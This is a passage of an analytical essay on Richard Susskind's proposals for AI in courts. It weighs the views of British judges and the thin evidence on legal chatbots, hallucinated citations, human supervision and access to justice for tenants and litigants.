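The exception for criminal law is sensible, but it is inconsistent with the rest of Susskind's argument. He criticises lawyers for treating the way they work as valuable in itself, but accepts that society might reasonably do the same in criminal cases. If a human should be present when a court convicts someone of burglary, it is hard to see why one needn't be present when a court takes a child from its parents. Yet he expects family law to change too, "differently, but sensitively", with help from systems that detect and express human-like emotions. He could reply that society will decide case by case what needs a human, but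 then he can't say in advance that criminal law is the only exception.

### AGI, risk and regulation

Susskind is much more worried about AI in general than about AI in the courts. Botsford quotes him in *How to Think About AI* as "increasingly concerned and sometimes even scared" by the problems it might cause. He described a "mountain range of threats" to Marr (2025), in *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It*, and the categories he named include:

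- existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival;
- catastrophic risks, which would do massive harm short of extinction;
- socioeconomic risks, such as mass unemployment;
- the risk of failing to use AI where it could help.

He was also concerned that a very small number of companies control the data, chips and computing power.

Much of his worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as systems apparently as capable as humans at all cognitive tasks. This definition is again based on outcomes, so a machine could qualify without thinking as people do. He told Marr that governments and businesses should plan for AGI between 2030 and 2035, though he doesn't predict that it will certainly arrive. In the Axiom podcast he called failing to plan "a dereliction of duty". He writes in the new edition of *The Future of Law* that AGI would be the most significant technological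 advance in history and that we are "comprehensively ill-prepared" for it.

Marr quotes Susskind as saying that the computing power available for training AI doubles every six months, so that 20 doublings in a decade would increase it a billion-fold. Twenty doublings would increase it only about a million-fold, so his figure is a thousand times too high. His case for planning doesn't depend on the higher figure, since a million-fold increase would be enough to justify concern.

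On regulation, Susskind mostly describes new capabilities the law needs. Botsford recounts that he wants legislatures that can produce rules "in weeks rather than years", a complete rethink of intellectual property, and a new form of legal personality that would give AI systems entitlements, duties and permissions. He also likes rules that a system enforces by design. At a London event summarised in Axiom's *The Legal Profession Isn't Ready for What's Coming* (2026), he compared this to solitaire on a phone, where a player can't put a red four under a red five. He doesn't want technologists to run the debate, and told Marr that the work needs the best economists, sociologists, lawyers and policymakers, on the scale of the Apollo programme.

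These proposals have drawbacks. A legislature that makes law in weeks has little time to consult the people affected. Legal personality for AI might help companies escape blame, but a tenant wronged by an AI system would want to sue somebody with money. Neither Botsford nor Marr reports a rule that Susskind would impose on the companies building the most powerful systems, such as a test the systems must pass before release.

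### How the hope and the warnings fit together

Susskind sees no contradiction between promoting AI and fearing it. On the Axiom podcast, he said that one can be "coherently both optimistic and pessimistic", because AI isn't a football team that people have to support or oppose. His list of risks includes failing to use AI, which would include leaving billions of people without legal help that a machine could provide.

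This position is consistent, since a government can welcome an AI service for tenants and still want strict controls on AI weapons. But the service and the weapons may both rely on models from the same few companies. A small state that uses a foreign company's model to settle its citizens' claims gives that company a place in its justice system, which is a good example of the concentrated power that worries Susskind. He doesn't make this connection in his conversations with Marr or the American Arbitration Association.

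At the London event, Susskind argued that regulation is slow, politically compromised and mostly national, although the problem is global, and he compared AI to nuclear technology. According to a paraphrase by Axiom, the host company, he became envoy specifically because he saw the Commonwealth as a possible vehicle for coordinated international influence. If so, he hoped to use the post to address the dangers he had warned about as well as to improve the courts. The July 2024 announcement is entirely about access to justice. Axiom also says that he "spent time" as envoy, which suggests that the role was over by June 2026, but it gives no end date.

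## Where judges and researchers disagree with him

Susskind wants people to judge AI by its results, and he expects most legal AI to need no human supervision by the early 2030s. Senior British judges disagree with one another about how far courts should accept these views, and researchers have found little evidence about AI's results for people with legal problems.

### Must a human decide?

Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks only people should judge cases. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* summarises an article he wrote for The Daily Telegraph in 2026. He accepts that AI can help a judge work through the mass of material in a complex fraud case. But he thinks it can't empathise with people and "their failings and their follies", and that a judge's impressions and moral responses are part of the job. He wants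 judges to check AI material for nuance and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy.

Susskind usually replies that only the outcome matters. Sumption's other argument is harder for Susskind to answer because it is about outcomes. Sumption expects people to accept a defeat less readily if it seems to come from a machine. A landlord who thinks a decision is illegitimate is more likely to appeal or refuse to pay, and then the tenant still doesn't have her deposit.

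In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, Sargeant (2026) found that even limited use of AI to assist tribunals may make them seem less fair and dignified to the public. Most of the research on attitudes used imaginary cases, though, and somebody who has waited a year for a hearing might feel differently.

Human decision-makers don't always show the empathy that Sumption values, either. Buckland (2025), in *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, describes the Single Justice Procedure, in which one magistrate in England and Wales decides minor criminal cases, such as speeding, from documents alone. It received more than 3.1 million cases between April 2019 and September 2023. In 2024 the Evening Standard found that the authorities had used it to prosecute a pensioner with Alzheimer's over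 £3.34. A former Lord Chief Justice, John Thomas, complained that prosecutors routinely didn't read defendants' letters explaining their difficulties. These defendants needed someone with time to read their files, and requiring a human decision-maker wouldn't have provided that time, since a human magistrate was already in charge.

Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, is far more willing than Susskind to let machines decide cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture given in Edinburgh in April, Vos (2026) predicts that lawyers and judges will use AI in every aspect of their work and that machines will decide many routine cases as reliably as judges do. The parties would have to agree at first, but he expects agreement to become automatic once people see how much faster and cheaper the machine is. One of his examples is compensation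 for personal injury, which he regards as largely a calculation once a system has access to all the recent awards.

Vos has given two different accounts of which decisions need a human. In February, in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) put humans at the centre of all "final justice decisions affecting people's lives", unless the person had accepted another method in advance. In Edinburgh two months later, he said that people would surely still be needed for final appeals about someone's basic legal rights, and to develop legal principles as society changes. A court order to leave a rented home affects a family's life, but few such cases reach a final appeal. Under the April wording, a machine might therefore make the only decision the family ever receives, even if the family never agreed to give up the human judge it would have had under the February wording.

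Susskind wants people to give up a human judge only with full information, and only after careful debate and new legislation. But a tenant who can have a machine's decision tomorrow or a judge's in a year isn't choosing very freely. Vos warned in Edinburgh that countries with large backlogs may adopt machine decisions without asking whether they suit the type of case.

Vos's main evidence that people will accept machines is eBay, which claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year, within 48 hours of referral and at no cost. But those disputes are mostly about small purchases, and a sales platform can often refund the buyer itself. A court that orders a landlord to return £900 still has to make him pay. Vos also thinks that younger people don't share their elders' hostility to machine decisions, but he cites no survey. In a lecture in Sydney in August 2026, he answered the argument about public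 confidence by saying that it would damage confidence if lawyers and courts "appeared protectionist" (Neilson 2026).

Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, takes a position between these two. He credits conversations with Susskind for some of his thinking and assumes that AGI will arrive within a decade, yet he reserves more for humans than Susskind does. He sorts cases into four tiers:

- Tier 0: humans decide serious crime, constitutional challenges, and cases involving vulnerable people, such as children or those with mental health problems.
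- Tier 1: humans decide moderately serious crime, larger civil claims and employment cases, with AI helping on research and analysis.
- Tier 2: AI decides minor traffic cases and small claims under human oversight.
- Tier 3: AI alone handles uncontested parking fines and automatic penalties, and anyone affected can ask for a human review.

This is a better scheme than Susskind's single possible exception for criminal law, because it depends mostly on what is at stake and who is involved. But it relies on the AI to detect when a case belongs in a higher tier. Buckland imagines a driver who contests a drink-driving ban because he was rushing his dangerously ill wife to hospital. Words like "emergency" and "hospital" in his statement should send the case to a person. That could work well for a defendant who explains himself, but it doesn't help one who is too confused to reply. Under the Single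 Justice Procedure, a magistrate can deal with a case if the defendant hasn't replied within 21 days. Buckland would need another way to find these people, such as a check against health or benefits records, which would raise privacy problems.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights is also an obstacle. It gives people the right to a hearing before "an independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos doubts that a machine can be one. In November 2026, Philip Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested two ways round this (Hilborne 2026, *Sales*). The parties could voluntarily waive the right, as the case law already allows. Or AI could make the first decision in areas such as planning and welfare, with a human court reviewing it, much as courts now review specialist officials. The second is promising because the machine wouldn't have to count as a tribunal. Sales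 also thought low-value civil disputes could be a place to experiment, but called serious criminal proceedings "a very different matter".

In the £900 deposit dispute, Buckland would let AI decide under human oversight, and Vos and Sales would consider letting a machine decide if both sides agreed. Susskind's proposal, in which the parties accept a prediction as binding, is close to all three views. Only Sumption would insist on a judge. On small claims, Susskind is closer to mainstream senior legal opinion in Britain than his forecasts make him sound.

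Susskind may meet more resistance elsewhere in the Commonwealth. India's Supreme Court published draft regulations in June 2026 which, according to the Africa Judges and Jurists Forum, would let courts use AI for research, translation, transcription and drafting but prohibit it from determining outcomes. Techweez (2026) reports that Kenya's draft judiciary policy follows UNESCO guidelines, under which judges also must not delegate decisions to machines. Both texts could still change. But India is the Commonwealth's largest member, and Susskind has used its backlog to show why courts need technology. If its judges adopt the draft, they will have agreed with him about that need but rejected his most ambitious proposal, which is to let AI determine outcomes.

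### Can AI work without supervision?

Susskind predicts that human checking will soon make AI's work worse more often than better. Sales worries that courts will still need people to check AI's work when nobody is left who can. Junior lawyers learn by reading 50 cases to find which ones matter, or by drafting a note that a senior colleague criticises in detail. If AI does this work, he said, a firm may raise its productivity this year while failing to develop its people "for 10 years to come". Judges who stop researching and writing for themselves would lose their skills too.

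Sales proposes a smaller "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges with more intensive training. Parts of the training would exclude AI, so that people learn to research, analyse and draft on their own before they supervise AI. Sales accepts that this may be "economically uncomfortable", since the profession would need fewer lawyers but have to spend more on some of them.

The cadre makes sense as insurance. If Susskind is right, the profession will have wasted some money on training people whose corrections do more harm than good. But courts would need a decade or so to produce experienced supervisors again if the training stopped and he turned out to be wrong. Law firms may not pay for this training, because competitors can hire away the lawyers they train. Judiciaries are more likely to provide it, though very small Commonwealth states would probably have to do so jointly.

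Sargeant found 45 AI tools in or around the UK justice system, but no evaluation of a UK system that examined whether human oversight was effective. Developers describe a human review of the output for 17 of the tools and no review for ten, and the position is unclear for the other 18. Susskind's forecast and Sales's proposal therefore rest on reasoning rather than on measurements of how well supervision works.

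Checking can fail even when a qualified lawyer is responsible for it. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled together on two cases involving invented citations, *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In the second, a claim for £89.4 million, the claimant's side cited 45 authorities, and 18 of them didn't exist. The client had done the research using AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that guidance to lawyers wasn't enough on its own. By April 2026, Sargeant reports, there were also at least 37 known UK cases in which invented citations revealed that people representing themselves had used AI. "Hallucinated" precedents have appeared in Kenya too, according to a reform commitment on the website of the Open Government Partnership, an international body to which governments submit such pledges.

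Vos told his Edinburgh audience that events had largely disproved the sceptics who said AI would never stop inventing cases. He is probably right about the trend, and the most alarming figures come from old systems. In a test Sargeant describes, Francine Ryan and Liz Hardie put questions from their legal advice clinic to four chatbots of the ChatGPT-4 generation, and only 13 per cent of the first answers were correct. The best models of late 2026 would surely do much better.

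A quarter of the answers in that test were wrong in law because of outdated statutes, missing time limits and similar errors, not invented cases. A missing time limit is much harder to notice than an invented case, which anyone with a legal database can identify in a minute.

Errors also vary by place. In 2025 Damian Curran and colleagues asked language models everyday legal questions set in three cities and measured how often the answers contained invented material. The average rate was 0.45 for Los Angeles, 0.55 for London and 0.61 for Sydney, and housing was the worst subject at about 0.65. They attribute the differences between cities partly to how much legal text about each place is online. The rates will have fallen since. But if the explanation is right, a tenant in Malawi or Tuvalu can expect worse answers than one in London from the same chatbot. Susskind's brief matters most in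 these countries.

Human supervision can improve an AI system when there is money for it. Beagle+, a chatbot that gives free legal information in British Columbia, answered about 70 per cent of 42 difficult questions correctly before its launch. Its developers at People's Law School then revised its instructions and content, and report more than 99 per cent accuracy across 5,300 conversations that lawyers reviewed. The later conversations may have been easier than the test questions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Alaska's court system began testing a chatbot on the estates of people who have died with 91 questions, but cut the set to 16 because it couldn't sustain the human review they required. Many Commonwealth courts have fewer staff to spare for such review than Alaska's.

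Vos objects to supervision because a judge who checks everything uses up the time that the machine saved. Buckland suggests that judges review a random sample instead. Suppose a system decides 10,000 small claims and gets 3 per cent wrong. A judge who re-examines one claim in 100 would find about three of the 300 mistakes. That is enough to warn the court if the system is performing very badly, but the other 297 or so people who wrongly lost would have to appeal or accept the result.

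Supervisors also need access to the system. Buckland recalls the Post Office scandal, in which British courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from faulty, non-AI accounting software. Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024. Britain had plenty of trained judges and lawyers, but the courts had accepted computer evidence without further testing, and the Post Office insisted that nothing was wrong. Most British AI tools whose developers name the underlying model use closed commercial models, which outsiders can test but can't inspect. Sales's experts would be poorly placed to supervise a system if they could see only its answers.

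### Does AI reach people who now lack justice?

The effect of AI on people with cases in the justice system is the most important question for Susskind's task as envoy, and it has the least evidence. Sargeant found no study that measured what happened to anyone whose case went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system. Of the 45 tools, 27 were already live, and 22 of those had no public evaluation. Only seven of the 45 had one, and the government had carried out three of those evaluations on its own products. The evaluators mostly asked staff how much time they saved and whether they liked the output.

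The tools are mainly for professionals. Sargeant counted 29 for judges, officials, lawyers and advisers and 16 for the public, and all 12 in courts and tribunals were for internal use. Faster transcription may well shorten the wait for everyone in the queue, but it won't help people whose problems never reach an adviser or a court. They make up most of the people in the estimates of unmet legal need, and their problems leave no records from which to train or test a system.

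In *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Sargeant describes her review as an argument for measuring what matters, "not an argument against AI in justice". In effect, she faults governments for not applying Susskind's own standard.

A few projects have at least surveyed their users. The best results come from JusticeBot, a free tool that academics built for disputes between landlords and tenants in Québec. It asks people structured questions and shows them similar past cases. It doesn't generate text, so it can't invent a precedent. People have used it more than 20,000 times. In surveys, 63 per cent of users said they understood their situation better, 66 per cent said they understood their next steps, and 89 per cent said they would recommend it. These results are encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and they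 don't show whether any tenant got her money back.

A British pilot went much worse. In 2020 the Ministry of Justice tested a chatbot for separating parents making arrangements for their children. Over 12 days, 1,121 people visited it, 26 per cent of them started a conversation, and 15 per cent of those, about 44 people, continued after the first exchange. Users soon noticed how little it covered and described it as a closed loop. Referrals to outside support reportedly tripled, which was a benefit, but the ministry dropped the tool.

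Philippa Webb, who co-founded the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, argues in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?* (2026) that many tools never get past the pilot stage and that involving communities from the start could be the key to making them work. The ministry's chatbot fits her account, since a few conversations with separated parents might have shown that its scope was too narrow. But consultation can't fix everything. Alaska's problem was the cost of checking answers, and a small country could design an excellent tool with its citizens and still be unable to keep it accurate.

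Modern chatbots avoid the closed loop because they will discuss anything, but users can miss their mistakes and leave out relevant facts. Margaret Hagan gave 15 American adults a fictional eviction notice and asked them to use Google's Bard to respond to it. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, and they didn't notice that its answers included invented cases and organisations in the wrong place. But seven treated the answers as a starting point for their own research. In the Czech Republic, Michal Kuk and Jakub Harašta analysed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people put to a legal tool based on GPT-4, and 70 per cent contained no facts about the person's situation. A current model can ask for those facts, as a good adviser would, so this part of the problem looks fixable.

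It isn't clear how many people already get legal help this way. Vos says that "literally everyone" now asks a machine before thinking of a human lawyer. In a national survey in late 2024, around 8 per cent of people in the UK had used a general chatbot for guidance on matters such as legal disputes or tax. Use has grown a great deal since then, but Vos is probably still overstating it.

Helping some people bring claims can make others wait longer. Vos expects AI to greatly increase the number of claims, because it can turn a pile of documents into an arguable case for free. Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division of the High Court in London, says this is already happening. In *Intelligence v Independence*, Rozenberg quotes her on a "boom in lengthy applications" from people without lawyers, many of which are unsound and all of which need a judge's attention. A government that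 gives its citizens AI for making claims will also have to give its courts a faster way to decide them, which strengthens the case for Susskind's online courts.

Evidence from poorer Commonwealth countries is even thinner. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* maps how selected countries use and regulate AI, but it concentrates on criminal proceedings and includes only what official sources explicitly mention. One of its British examples is a police system that sifted the evidence in 27 complex cases in 30 hours. The Atlas is useful for learning what governments say they do in criminal justice, but it can't show whether a magistrate in Malawi uses a chatbot or whether anyone there has used one to recover unpaid wages.

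Kenya's plans show some of what reaching people would involve. Many of its poor litigants speak local languages and aren't fluent in English or Kiswahili, according to the commitment on the Open Government Partnership's website. The draft judiciary policy proposes help desks at Huduma Centres, where Kenyans go for government services in person, so that people with few digital skills don't fall further behind. This is a sensible answer to the doubts the audience raised at Susskind's March 2025 keynote, but the help desks need staff, which makes AI more expensive than it looks.

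In London, the social enterprise Change Please is running a randomised controlled trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot that assesses people's housing situation, gives advice from approved sources and drafts their letters. It is working with Southwark Council, King's College London and the Centre for Homelessness Impact, and expects results in spring 2027. Random assignment should show what difference the chatbot itself makes, which JusticeBot's surveys couldn't. A Commonwealth government could copy the design at modest cost to test its own tenancy or wages tool.
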